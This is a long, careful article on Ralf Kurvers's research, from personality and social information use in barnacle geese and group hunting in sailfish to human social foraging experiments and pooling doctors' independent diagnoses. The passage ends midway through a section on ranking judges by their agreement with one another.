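# Ralf Kurvers: from animal groups to human and human–AI collective intelligence

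## Training in ecology and early work on geese and fish

Ralf H. J. M. Kurvers is a behavioural biologist who studies how animals and people make decisions in groups. He heads the Collective Intelligence research area at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. He first studied geese and fish, then people, including doctors making diagnoses. Since 2022 he has also worked on an EU-funded project about groups that combine human judgments with those of AI systems. He has published almost all of this work with co-authors.

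Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve a problem better than its members could alone. A flock may notice a fox that a single bird, feeding with its head down, would miss. This advantage depends on how information passes between animals. Behavioural ecologists distinguish personal from social information, a distinction that Kurvers uses throughout his work. In *Personality types vary in their personal and social information use*, Smit and van Oers describe personal information as what an animal gathers by dealing with its surroundings itself, and social information as what it gathers by observing others. A goose that walks to a patch of grass and finds it bare has personal information. If it sees other geese feeding on a patch, it has social information, which takes less effort to gather but may be wrong.

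Kurvers first asked whether some animals rely on others more than their flock mates do. This question involves animal personality, meaning differences in behaviour between individuals that stay consistent over time and across situations. The term does not imply a human-like inner life. A goose has a personality in this sense if, for example, it is slow to approach unfamiliar objects in November and still slow in December.

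Kurvers trained as an ecologist. His earlier CV at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development lists a bachelor's degree in forest and nature conservation (1999–2003) and a master's in ecology and management (2003–2005), both from Wageningen University in the Netherlands. He then spent a year studying philosophy at postgraduate level at Radboud University in Nijmegen and another as a research associate at the Max Planck Institute for Ornithology in Radolfzell, in a group working on sexual signals. In 2007 he returned to Wageningen for a PhD in its Resource Ecology Group. After finishing in 2011, he moved to Berlin on a Rubicon fellowship, a Dutch grant for researchers with a recent doctorate, and worked at the Leibniz Institute of Freshwater Ecology and Inland Fisheries (IGB) until 2014. He joined the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in 2015. In 2019 he became a senior research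 scientist there and joined the Berlin research cluster Science of Intelligence as an external principal investigator.

### Bold and shy geese

Kurvers's doctoral thesis, *Personality in a group living species*, is about barnacle geese, which feed, roost and migrate in large flocks. Kurvers argued that whether an animal uses personal or social information depends partly on the individual, whereas ecologists at the time assumed that it depended only on the circumstances.

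To test that, he and his co-authors needed a boldness score for each bird. They kept a flock of captive-born geese in an aviary at the Netherlands Institute of Ecology in Heteren. *Boldness affects foraging decisions in barnacle geese* (Kurvers, Nolet and colleagues, 2012) describes the test, which 46 geese took twice in late 2008. Each goose first got used to an empty arena over five visits. Then the researchers put an unfamiliar object in the middle, a green plastic mat in one test and a brown deep-pile rug in the other, and let the goose in alone for ten minutes. They recorded how close it came and how long it took to get within 50 centimetres. The two measures were so closely correlated that a single combined score, higher for bolder geese, captured 87% of the variation in one test and 90% in the other.

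The scores were also stable. Their repeatability, the share of total variation that comes from differences between individuals rather than between one bird's two tests, was 0.82. A value of 1 would mean that every goose scored the same both times. The tests were only weeks apart, though, so this figure alone is weak evidence about whether a bold goose stays bold for years.

The first result, on leadership, appeared in *Personality differences explain leadership in barnacle geese* (2009). The team released geese in pairs and noted which bird went first towards a patch of food. They also measured body size, dominance, general activity and willingness to explore an open space. Leading correlated strongly with boldness towards the strange object, but not with dominance rank, activity or exploration. A goose's arrival at the food also depended partly on how bold its companion was.

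A second experiment separated deciding where to go from going first. For *The effect of boldness on decision-making in barnacle geese is group-size-dependent*, Kurvers, Adamczyk and colleagues (2010) built a labyrinth with two mirrored corridors, one leading home to the aviary and the other to a dead end. They taught the route to four geese of middling boldness. In each of 28 trials, one of these demonstrators entered with a goose that did not know the way. This newcomer was bold in 14 trials and shy in the other 14. The newcomer chose a corridor first in 11 trials, and bolder newcomers were more likely to do so. Each extra point of boldness multiplied the odds by an estimated 2.4. When the demonstrator chose first, the newcomer followed in 15 of 17 trials.

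The geese were reluctant to separate even when one went the wrong way, so a bold bird can delay a better-informed one. Three newcomers took the wrong corridor, and in two of those cases the bird that knew the way waited for its companion to return before they took the correct one together.

Eight months later the team repeated the experiment with three demonstrators and one newcomer, and no longer found an effect of boldness. A demonstrator went first in 26 of 28 trials, and the newcomer always followed. Kurvers and his co-authors suggest that personality matters less in larger groups. They may be right, but the number of informed birds also rose from one to three, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Only two newcomers went first, which left little variation for boldness to explain. The evidence from pairs is also modest, since the effect, tested with 28 birds, was only just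 statistically significant (p = 0.046).

### Why shy geese live off the finds of others

Animals that feed in groups can look for food themselves or wait for others to find it and then join them. Ecologists call the first tactic producing and the second scrounging. Scrounging works well when most of the group produces, but badly when most of the group scrounges. In *The effect of personality on social foraging*, Kurvers, Prins and colleagues (2010) counted how often bold and shy geese found food patches and how often they joined patches that other birds had found. Shy geese joined more often, and bold geese tended to spend more time feeding.

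Shy geese might scrounge because they are good at it, being quick to spot opportunities and attentive to what others are doing, or because they are bad at producing, since going off alone is harder for them. Counting how often each bird finds food or joins others in a freely mixing flock cannot show which explanation is right, because each bird picks its own role and reacts to the roles of the others.

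In the 2012 study, Kurvers and colleagues imposed the roles. They put a piece of fresh turf at the far end of an arena and timed how long each of 20 female geese took to reach it. In some trials a companion sat behind a wire partition next to the turf, so the goose joined another goose by walking to it. In others the companion sat near the entrance, so the goose had to leave it to reach the turf. In a third kind of trial there was no companion.

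Bold geese reached the grass sooner than shy geese when they were alone and when they had to leave a companion behind. When the companion was at the food, boldness made no detectable difference, although the team had predicted that shy geese would be faster. This fits the second explanation better than the first. Shy birds found it hard to set off alone, but not when a companion was already at the food.

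In his thesis, Kurvers reached the same view using a simulation in which feeding tactics and boldness evolved together. Bold individuals evolved to use both tactics, while shy ones only scrounged. He concluded that social information is more useful to shy geese because collecting their own has greater drawbacks for them. Neither the simulation nor an experiment with the geese supported the popular idea that both types persist because whichever is rarer does better. The simulations suggested instead that both persist because conditions vary from place to place or year to year, which could favour boldness in one population and shyness in another.

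The best known of the goose experiments tested whether the birds use what they see other geese doing. According to *Personality of geese determines their foraging behaviour*, a 2010 Wageningen University press release, a goose watched two groups of other geese for a minute and a half. One group had food and the other had none, and their behaviour differed visibly. The watching goose then chose a side, and there was food for it only on the side where it had seen geese eating. Kurvers, van Oers and colleagues (2010) found in *Personality predicts the use of social information* that the bolder a goose was, the less it used what it had seen. Birds that did not follow the other geese spent less time feeding, whatever their personality.

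Then the researchers made the information false by putting the food on the side where the other geese had gone hungry. The shy geese went to the wrong side at first but stopped after a few attempts. According to the press release, the bold geese were never fooled because they had never used the information. The scientific abstract describes a gradual trend rather than a clean split between shy and bold geese, and reports that geese at every level of boldness learned to ignore the false cue. I think the abstract's version is safer.

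The reversal also limits the thesis's argument, because it shows that although personality affected how readily a goose relied on others, a few bad experiences were enough to override this effect.

All these birds lived in one captive flock, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in the wild. Aplin, Farine and colleagues (2014), in *Individual-level personality influences social foraging and collective behaviour in wild birds*, called the evidence on personality and leadership equivocal and largely confined to laboratories. Kurvers, Prins and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of personality on social information use*, describe catching wild barnacle geese, testing their personality and watching how they used social information, but their conference abstract gives no result for the wild birds.

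Other teams have mostly found similar results. The University of Vienna's *What geese teach us about leadership and followers* describes four years of observations of a marked greylag flock in Austria. Personality traits persisted for years, and bold birds tended to lead. Roncoroni, Ersoy and Bijleveld (2024), in *Slow-exploring captive red knots were quicker to find food*, found that fast explorers discovered food sooner when alone, while slow explorers had the advantage in groups. In zebra finches, however, shy birds relied more on finding their own food where one bird could defend a patch, which suggests that the link between shyness and scrounging depends on whether latecomers can get a share.

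### Berlin, networks and sailfish

In Berlin, Kurvers continued to study the same question with new colleagues and different animals. His Rubicon project was titled "Who leads, who follows? Linking personality to collective decision making". At IGB he worked with Jens Krause, a biologist who studies collective behaviour across many species and became one of his most frequent co-authors.

One early product was a 2014 review, *The evolutionary and ecological consequences of animal social networks*, which Kurvers wrote with Krause, Darren Croft, Alexander Wilson and Max Wolf. Such a network maps who associates with whom, with animals as points and their contacts as lines. The goose experiments had left these networks out by design, because the researchers chose which companion each bird met. In a free-living population, an animal meets some neighbours daily and others never, so the information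 it can pick up depends on both its place in the network and its personality.

In *The Evolution of Lateralization in Group Hunting Sailfish*, Kurvers, Krause and colleagues (2017) examined how individual differences affect the group as a whole. Sailfish are large ocean predators that take turns attacking schools of sardines, slashing or tapping at them with a long bill, to the left or to the right. A fish that always strikes to the same side may get very good at it, but it also becomes predictable, which is a disadvantage because sardines are more agile than sailfish. The researchers proposed that hunting in groups removes this disadvantage.

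*Lateralisation helps sailfish snatch sardines* describes how the researchers filmed wild sailfish while snorkelling off Cancún and told them apart by their dorsal fins. They recorded 365 attacks by 73 fish, in 11 groups of up to 14, according to Tittmann's *Together we are unpredictable*, a press release from IGB. Individual fish favoured one side, and those with the stronger preference caught more sardines. An average of five attacks per fish is little evidence of any one animal's preference, so the physical evidence is important. The team examined the tiny teeth on sailfish bills and found them more worn on one side than on the other.

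The group benefits because about half the fish preferred the left and half the right. If, for illustration, every fish struck to its favoured side 80% of the time, a lone fish would have a bias of 0.6 (80% minus 20%). In a group of fish drawn at random, left and right biases partly cancel, and the group's typical bias shrinks with the square root of its size, to 0.3 for four fish and 0.2 for nine. The team did a similar calculation for random groups of 1 to 15 of the fish they had seen hunting, and found the same kind of decline. The benefit depends on the fish taking turns, because if one fish made all the attacks, the sardines would face its full bias regardless of the group's size.

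The measurements showed that specialist sailfish catch more and that mixed groups are harder to predict. The idea that sardines learn a lone hunter's habit and exploit it is an inference. Kurvers went a little further in the press release, saying that larger groups have a more even balance of sides and more success. He also compared sailfish with people, about 90% of whom are right-handed, and suggested that sharing a preferred hand helps people cooperate while left-handers gain from being unpredictable in a fight. The sailfish data are not evidence for or against that suggestion.

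In 2022, a team that again included Kurvers and Krause reported in *Mechanisms of prey division in striped marlin, a marine group hunting predator* that some marlin got to the prey more often than others, but individuals did not differ in how efficiently they caught it.

### From fish to people

Kurvers's work on people began during the Berlin fellowship, well before the sailfish paper. IGB's publication list has three relevant papers from 2013, all with Krause: one on collective cognition in humans, one on accurate decisions in an uncertain world, and one on how people adjust their quorum thresholds in a simulated predator detection task. A quorum threshold is the number of others who must act before an individual joins in. The goose labyrinth paper had already discussed quorum thresholds as a way for animals to weigh what others do against what they know themselves.

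Max Wolf, who co-wrote two of those three papers, had a similar background and had written his doctoral thesis on the evolution of animal personalities (Wolf, 2009). In 2015 Wolf, Krause and Kurvers published their first studies of medical decisions. Work on animals continued, with papers on guppies, sticklebacks and marlin over the following years.

His grants show the same overlap. From 2016 to 2019 the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded his project on the role of individual differences in collective behaviour, a topic close to that of his goose thesis. His next DFG grant, for 2021 to 2024, was for research on human foraging in the wild. He has also presented fish and people as one subject in public, in a talk with the Berlin researcher Pawel Romanczuk titled "Collective Intelligence or Collective Stupidity? From Fish Schools to Human Groups". The Telegraph, an Indian newspaper, interviewed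 him about it. Krause draws the same connection. In *As a child, I found the way birds fly in flocks*, an interview by Cashin-Garbutt (2021), his example of collective stupidity was pedestrians crossing at a red light.

Since 2015 Kurvers has been based at the Center for Adaptive Rationality, a department of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development headed by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig. Its researchers study how people make decisions with limited time, knowledge and computing power, and when simple rules serve them well or badly. Their topics vary widely, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *SPOTLIGHT 2026* (2026) presents the center's work on misinformation alongside a piece on when ignorance is smart. Kurvers had spent years studying when a goose should trust its neighbours, and his new colleagues were asking similar questions about people. Hertwig and his colleague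 Stefan Herzog soon joined Krause and Wolf among his regular co-authors.

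## How people combine their own knowledge with what others do

Like Kurvers's geese, people can search for themselves or follow someone who seems to have found something. Much of his research on how people make that choice took place at the Berlin cluster Science of Intelligence. Humboldt University of Berlin's *EXC 2002/2* describes the cluster's aim as a principled understanding of intelligence in living and artificial agents, which should also help engineers build machines that cope with the real world.

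Science of Intelligence's profile *Ralf Kurvers* lists him on three projects, numbered 26, 34 and 51. He led the first, from 2020 to 2024, with Ralph Hertwig and Pawel Romanczuk, who works on theoretical biology at Humboldt University. Alan Tump, a biologist with a doctorate from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, was the project's postdoctoral researcher. According to Science of Intelligence's *The collective dynamics underlying personal and social information integration*, the team planned to study single people first, then groups interacting in real time, then networks. They also planned to write algorithms for robot swarms, but the project's summary of results covers only a model and experiments on human choices.

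The cluster's second funding phase began in January 2026, with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development as a partner. Kurvers is still a principal investigator in the cluster, according to Science of Intelligence's *What ice-fishing competitions reveal about human decision-making*. The University of Eastern Finland's *What ice fishing competitions reveal about human decision making* lists TU Berlin as his second affiliation. Neither mentions a project of his in the new phase.

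### When early choices spread

An information cascade is a run of decisions in which later individuals copy earlier ones, so that an early error can spread. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* gives an example with two burger restaurants. Alice has reason to think the first is better, but she sees Bob and Carol choose the second. If she gives each of their choices the same weight as her own evidence, the second restaurant leads two to one, so she goes there too. The next customer sees three people in the second restaurant, even though Alice's own evidence favored the first and Carol may have been copying Bob.

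*Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* describes an experiment in which the economists Anderson and Holt studied this with two urns. One urn might hold two white balls and one black, and the other two black and one white. Suppose that people take turns to draw a ball in private from the same urn, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. If the first two draw white and name the mostly white urn, a third person who draws black should still agree with them, because two white draws and one black make that urn twice as likely as the other. Everyone afterwards should also name the mostly white urn, whatever they draw. When the urn is in fact the mostly black one, the first two draws are both white one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3), and everyone then gets the answer wrong despite reasoning sensibly.

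Models of cascades usually assume that people decide in a random order. Outside the laboratory, people choose when to decide, and those who decide quickly may differ from those who wait. In *Wise or mad crowds?*, Tump, Pleskac and Kurvers (2020) built a model that includes this timing and tested it on a task in which people decided one after another and early choices could influence later ones.

They started from the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of how a person chooses between two options and how long it takes. Evidence builds up in small, noisy steps until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person then chooses the corresponding option. The average speed and direction of the build-up is called the drift. In the social version, other people's choices change the drift. Tump, Deffner and colleagues (2023), in *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making*,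 give a simple form:

drift = personal drift + *s* × (number who have chosen A − number who have chosen B)

Here *s* is how strongly a person responds to others' choices. Suppose someone's own evidence points weakly to B, with a drift of −0.1, and *s* is 0.1. Once three people have chosen A and nobody has chosen B, the drift becomes −0.1 + 0.3 = +0.2. The person now leans towards A without learning anything new about the question itself.

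The model captured both what people chose in the 2020 experiment and when. Tump, Pleskac and Kurvers concluded that combining personal and social information over time produced beneficial cascades, whose quality depended on how accuracy, confidence and response time were related.

Simulations in the 2023 review show why the link between speed and accuracy matters. People who are better at the task gather evidence faster, so they tend to decide early and correctly, and others can follow them. But people may also decide early because they settle for little evidence. Their choices are often wrong and mislead more careful people who are still waiting. Speed is therefore a useful signal only when it comes from skill. The model also allows for people with quorum thresholds, who copy only large majorities. Their early choices stay fairly independent, so individual errors can cancel out.

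Some of these predictions have serious implications. In simulators, individual police officers typically decide to shoot faster than they decide not to. Tump and colleagues therefore predict that officers facing a suspect together will be more likely to shoot, because the faster decision is the first one their colleagues see. They also point out that nobody knew how such biases affect decisions when several officers are present. In a related simulation in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, Tump, Wolf and colleagues (2022) let decision strategies evolve when one kind of error was more harmful than the other. A lone individual benefits from a bias towards the safer choice. In large cooperative groups, no such bias evolved, because it would have set off false cascades. Selfish individuals evolved stronger biases, which harmed the group.

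If other people's choices act only through the model's drift, they should have more influence the earlier they arrive. Tump, Wollny-Huttarsch and colleagues (2024), in *Earlier social information has a stronger influence on judgments*, confirmed this prediction in two experiments, one of which showed early and late information for equally long. They also found an immediate jump in evidence when the information appeared, about four times as large as the gradual effect. The simple equation above omits this jump. Researchers outside Berlin have also used the general approach. Deng and Rangel (2025), in *When to drop an important piece of information?*, applied drift-diffusion models to cascades in a hidden network of people deciding in real time.

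### Searching for coins under individual and group pay

In choice tasks like these, the only drawback of copying is the time it takes. A goose has to walk to the bird that has found food, and may arrive too late. Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024) recreated this problem in a computer game in *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*. Dominik Deffner, who had worked on the evolution of social learning, led the study at the Center for Adaptive Rationality. Kurvers was the senior author, and Romanczuk was a co-author.

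The 160 participants, in groups of four, searched a virtual courtyard 90 metres square for buried coins. Each saw only what was in front of their own avatar. When a player reached a patch of coins, a metal detector lit up and the avatar began to dig. The other players could see the digging and come to join in, but every coin they took left one fewer for the player who had found the patch.

Each group played four rounds of twelve minutes. Two rounds had 5 patches of 48 coins and two had 15 patches of 16, so the courtyard always held 240 coins. Theories of producing and scrounging, to which Kurvers had contributed a 2012 paper with Hamblin and Giraldeau, predict more scrounging when patches are rich and hard to find. The researchers paid half the groups by each player's own coins and half by the group's average. They expected less scrounging under group pay, because a player who joins a patch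 mostly takes coins a teammate would have collected anyway.

Players did join others more often when patches were few and rich. In those rounds, individuals who scrounged more collected more coins, but groups collected fewer when more players crowded onto the same patch. Under individual pay, players earned about 8 fewer coins per round with few rich patches than with many poor ones (90% interval 0.5 to 16.7). Under group pay, earnings did not differ between the two kinds of rounds.

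The benefit of group pay took time to appear. In the first round, the benefit in courtyards with few, rich patches was about 3 coins per player, with an interval that easily included zero. It was about 15 coins (4 to 26) when players met such a courtyard for the second time in a row. I therefore think the result reflects how people learn under different incentives more than an immediate change in how selfishly they play.

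Counting how often players joined a patch misses some of their decisions. A player may set off towards a digging teammate and arrive after the last coin has gone, or find a new patch on the way. The team therefore used a hidden Markov model, which infers hidden states from observable behaviour. The model used each player's turns, heading and distance to others to estimate, second by second, whether the player was exploring alone or moving towards a successful teammate.

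This gave somewhat clearer evidence about pay. When there were few rich patches, players were more likely to switch to following under individual pay than under group pay, by 0.04 (0.002 to 0.07). The difference in joining rates was 0.06, but its interval included zero (−0.03 to 0.16). Under group pay, players also became choosier over time, increasingly preferring nearby patches with fewer people.

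The game's rules made joining bad for the group, because a second digger took coins but created none. Forty people who played alone collected more on average than people in groups. The result should apply best to situations where joiners also take without adding, such as boats converging on one fishing ground. It should apply less to groups in which extra members add something, like the sailfish taking turns at a school of sardines. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* describes a newer experiment closer to that case, in which groups of people track a moving resource, as fish had to do in earlier experiments.

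Independent support for the effect of incentives comes from a quite different task, estimating quantities. Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, found that people conformed more when they were rewarded individually, which made the group's estimate less accurate. Rewarding the group as a whole preserved the diversity of opinions.

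### Switching between search and copying in Minecraft

The researchers were surprised that players in the courtyard who had gone a long time without finding coins were no more likely to follow others. By contrast, *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging* (Wu, Deffner and colleagues, 2025) found that players in the video game Minecraft were more likely to follow others after a long time without success. Charley Wu, a cognitive scientist at the University of Tübingen, led this study, and Kurvers was again the senior author.

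The field held 400 pumpkin or watermelon blocks, a quarter of which contained a reward. Breaking a block took 2.25 seconds, and a reward produced a blue splash that other players could see. In some rounds the rewards were clustered, so a splash meant that more were likely to be nearby. In other rounds they were scattered at random, and a splash gave no information about neighbouring blocks. The 128 participants played 16 two-minute rounds, some alone and some in groups of four, and knew in advance which kind of round was coming. The researchers recorded each player's position and heading 20 times a second and reconstructed what had been on each player's screen.

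Players can end up close together without following one another if they all head for the same cluster of rewards. To account for this, the team overlaid solo rounds that four people had played on identical fields, as if the four had shared one field. Compared with this baseline, players in groups followed one another more when rewards were clustered and less when they were random.

Wu and colleagues then compared eight models of which block a player would break next. The best model for group rounds combined two tendencies, both of which depended on the time since the player's last reward. One was area-restricted search, a pattern also known in animals, in which players stayed close after a success and moved further away after failures. The other was an attraction to players they had just seen succeed, which grew with the time since their own last reward. There was no detectable attraction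 to unsuccessful players. The model could therefore distinguish copying success from simply moving towards other players, which the average distance between players could not do.

People did not fully adapt when rewards were random. Successful players still attracted others, roughly 30% as strongly as when rewards were clustered. Wu and colleagues suggest that copying success may be a hard habit to drop, or that participants saw patterns in the random fields.

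Players who adjusted their copying more to their own success collected more rewards in group rounds. This is a correlation, since nobody trained some players to be more flexible. Being in a group gave no overall advantage once the researchers accounted for rewards running out faster. Science of Intelligence's *Using the video game Minecraft to understand human social learning* suggests that the results could help in designing learning environments. A two-minute search for pumpkins seems weak evidence for that, because one classmate finding knowledge does not usually leave less for the others.

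Failure encouraged copying in Minecraft but not in the courtyard. This may be because a digging avatar in the courtyard was a reliable sign of coins, worth following regardless of one's own success, whereas a splash in Minecraft only made nearby blocks more likely to hold a reward. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

### Ice fishing in Finland

Kurvers had kept working with animals in the field, for example on a study of fish, *Causal evidence for the adaptive benefits of social foraging in the wild* (Snijders, Krause and colleagues, 2021). "We wanted to get out of the lab," he told Science of Intelligence about his next study of people. His team used cameras and GPS tracking, as biologists do to study animal groups.

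For *High-precision tracking of human foragers reveals adaptive social information use* (2026), Schakowski, Deffner and colleagues followed 74 experienced ice fishers in eastern Finland through ten three-hour contests over two winters. The research institutes report ten lakes, but *Tracking Finland's ice fishers reveals how social information guides foraging decisions*, Beckwith's summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports six. GPS watches and cameras worn by the fishers recorded 477 fishing trips and 16,055 decisions for or against a location. The team also had depth maps of the lakebeds.

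Fishers who had just caught something searched nearby and relied less on what others were doing. Those with little success moved towards places where other people were fishing. This matches the Minecraft result, and because these fishers had more than 40 years of experience on average, beginners' confusion in an unfamiliar game is unlikely to explain it. When fishers left a spot depended mainly on the time since their last catch, and a first catch made them stay longer. They also stayed slightly longer when others were around.

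In *Socioecology drives adaptive social foraging dynamics in the wild*, researchers used a cognitive model to jointly estimate how each fisher was influenced by their own catches, the positions of others and the shape of the lakebed, although all three changed as people moved. Depth had only a small influence on where people went and did not reliably predict what they caught. Simulations based on the model linked these individual habits to a group pattern in which people searched more locally where more of them were gathered.

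The researchers could not control where people fished or see how many fish were under the ice. If a crowd forms over a good shoal, people may stay there partly because they notice signs of fish that the cameras and maps missed. The coin game controls for this better because its designers knew where every coin was. The contests involve skilled people doing something they care about, but they take place on open ice, where rivals are easy to watch. The balance between personal and social information could be different in a forest, or among people who share their catch.

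The differences between fishers also need to be interpreted cautiously. Women relied more on social cues on average, but Beckwith attributes this more to culture and social norms than to gender alone. Older fishers stayed longer in one place. Individual results were hard to predict, and Schakowski says much of the final ranking was due to luck.

Todd and Hills (2026), in *Should I stay or should I go with them*, call the tendency to approach and stay near others "socialtaxis", and argue that researchers should reconsider how foraging evolved to include social information. The contests show that modern people forage this way, which could reflect an evolved tendency or decades of learning from other fishers. Science of Intelligence suggests that the findings could also help explain how hotspots form and how to prevent overfishing, though the contests measured where people went over three hours,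 not what happened to the fish stocks afterwards.

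## Pooling independent judgments in medicine

In Kurvers's medical studies, each doctor judges a case alone, and a fixed rule then combines, or pools, the answers into one decision. Unlike the players and fishers in his foraging studies, the doctors cannot watch one another, so they cannot copy an early mistake and start an information cascade.

### Why a majority can beat its members

Suppose three doctors each get a yes-or-no decision right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five such doctors and 90.1% with nine. According to the Condorcet Jury Theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows if every member is right more than half the time, and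 approaches zero if every member is right less than half the time.

The theorem assumes independence, but real doctors often find the same cases hard, and pooling cannot cancel out the errors they share. If all three doctors always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right 70% of the time, no better than one of them. If they gave identical answers in half the cases and independent ones in the other half, the majority would be right 74.2% of the time, so half the gain from pooling would disappear. Even a very large group of such doctors could not exceed 85%.

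Other mistakes are closer to random, as when experts sometimes give different answers on judging the same case twice. In *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between‑expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues studied this inconsistency using mammograms and images of the lower spine. Pooling should work well against such errors, since one doctor's lapse does not make another's more likely.

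### Three rules for reading mammograms

Max Wolf led the first of the breast cancer studies, *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015). It used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. In each reading, a radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, and the researchers knew which women had cancer. The researchers simulated groups on a computer by drawing up to 15 radiologists at random and combining the answers they had already given, and repeated this 2,500 times.

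A radiologist who recalls women more readily will catch more cancers but also alarm more healthy women. A single accuracy figure would not show this trade-off. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of women with cancer (the true positive rate) and 33.6% of women without cancer (the false positive rate).

The simplest of the three rules was a majority vote. The quorum rule replaced the threshold of one half with another share of the group. The team set that share midway between the group's average true and false positive rates on half of the mammograms, then tested the rule on the other half. The weighted quorum rule also weighted each radiologist's vote by accuracy, using log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for someone who is right with probability *p*. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time then counts about 3.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time.

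All three rules caught more cancers than a single radiologist and recalled fewer healthy women. Weighted quorums were slightly more accurate overall than plain quorums, which were more accurate than majorities. Most of the improvement came with groups of up to nine. Lowering the quorum catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, so the team could also choose which kind of error to reduce. At about the same false positive rate as a single radiologist, five radiologists together caught 86.1% of cancers. At about the same true positive rate, they recalled 22.6% of the healthy women, which would mean 110 fewer needless recalls for every 1,000 women without cancer.

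These radiologists were reading a test set, and people may recall patients more readily when nobody actually has to come back. The data also could not show whether a fixed rule beats the usual European practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and discuss it if they disagree. And five readings cost more than one. Wolf and colleagues suggested having two radiologists read every mammogram and a larger group vote only when those two disagree.

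Pooling skin cancer diagnoses gave a similar result the same year. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer* reports that three independent opinions were enough to beat the best individual, and that the benefit levelled off at about ten opinions.

### When half is the wrong threshold

Majority voting worked for the mammograms because 50% happens to lie between 33.6% and 76.2%. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, explain why this matters. Wolf and Krause were the other two authors. Condorcet's theorem describes each judge by one accuracy figure and so treats misses and false alarms as equally likely. In a large group, though, the share of members who say yes settles near the true positive rate when the disease is present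 and near the false positive rate when it is absent. To tell the two situations apart, the quorum *q* has to lie between them:

false positive rate < *q* < true positive rate

Suppose a hypothetical disease affects one patient in ten, and each doctor detects it in 40% of the patients who have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those who do not. A majority vote among many such doctors will miss nearly every case, because only about 40% of them will say yes to a sick patient. The vote will still be right about 90% of the time, because 90% of the patients are healthy. Each doctor is right 89.5% of the time, and applying Condorcet's theorem to that overall figure would wrongly predict an almost perfect majority vote.

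A lower quorum fixes this. If nine of these doctors need only three votes to report the disease, they detect it in 77% of sick patients, compared with 27% under majority rule, and wrongly report it in less than 1% of healthy ones. In a small group, however, a quorum between one doctor's detection rate and false-alarm rate does not always improve both. With a quorum of two out of nine, the group would detect 93% of cases but raise false alarms for 7% of healthy patients, slightly more than one doctor alone.

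The same reasoning applies to animals watching for predators. When missing a predator is much worse than fleeing for nothing, each animal should flee at faint signs. If each one flees 60% of the time when there is no predator, a flock that leaves whenever half its members do will hardly ever feed, so it needs a quorum well above half. The more readily individuals flee, the higher the quorum should be. Marshall and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why quorums are so common in nature, though their analysis assumes that group members judge independently and want the same thing.

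### When the best doctor should decide alone

Both cancer studies from 2015 reported that groups beat their best member. In the 2016 paper *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers and Wolf, joined by Herzog and Hertwig, described when this fails. The team used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*. They tested the majority rule and a rule that adopts the most confident doctor's answer.

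Under either rule, a group could beat its best member only if its members were similarly accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, pooling gave worse results than the best doctor alone, regardless of the group's size or how accurate that doctor was.

An example with three independent doctors shows why. If two are each right 70% of the time and the third 75%, their majority is right 80.5% of the time, which is better than any of them alone. If the third is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker doctors sometimes outvote the best one. With the other two at 70%, the majority beats the best doctor only if that doctor is right less than about 84.5% of the time. The mammography study had averaged its results over randomly drawn groups, which could hide groups of unequal doctors that would have done better by following their best member.

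The pattern also appears when people can talk to each other. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* reports that communicating groups detected signals better than their best member only when the members had similar abilities.

For hospitals that already have two doctors read each mammogram, the 2016 result suggests pairing doctors of similar accuracy. That requires knowing how accurate each doctor is, which is easy to arrange in research. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) had 13 people's readings of the same 300 X-rays of the lower spine, along with the correct answers. They could use 70% of the images to identify the best reader, then compare that person with a majority on the rest. Majorities were more accurate than the average reader here too, with the largest gain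 between one reader and three. Hospitals often have no such records of readings and correct answers, since it may take years to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and there may be legal or ethical obstacles to tracking each doctor's accuracy.

### Finding accurate judges without an answer key

Kurvers, Herzog, Hertwig, Wolf, Krause and others worked on this problem next. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019), they showed that in yes-or-no decisions, people who agree more often with others tend to be more accurate.

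Two people agree when both are right or when both are wrong. If one is right with probability *p*₁ and the other with probability *p*₂, and their errors are independent, they agree in this share of cases:

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

A doctor who is right 90% of the time will agree with a colleague who is right 70% of the time in 66% of cases. A doctor who is right 60% of the time will agree with that colleague in 54%. Someone who counts agreements can therefore rank the two doctors without knowing the correct answer to any case. The difference in agreement equals the difference in accuracy multiplied by (2*p* − 1), where *p* is the colleague's accuracy. At *p* = 0.5 the difference is zero, and below that the worse doctor agrees more often. The method averages each person's agreement with everyone else, so it only requires the others to be right more often than wrong on average, even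 if one particular colleague is not.

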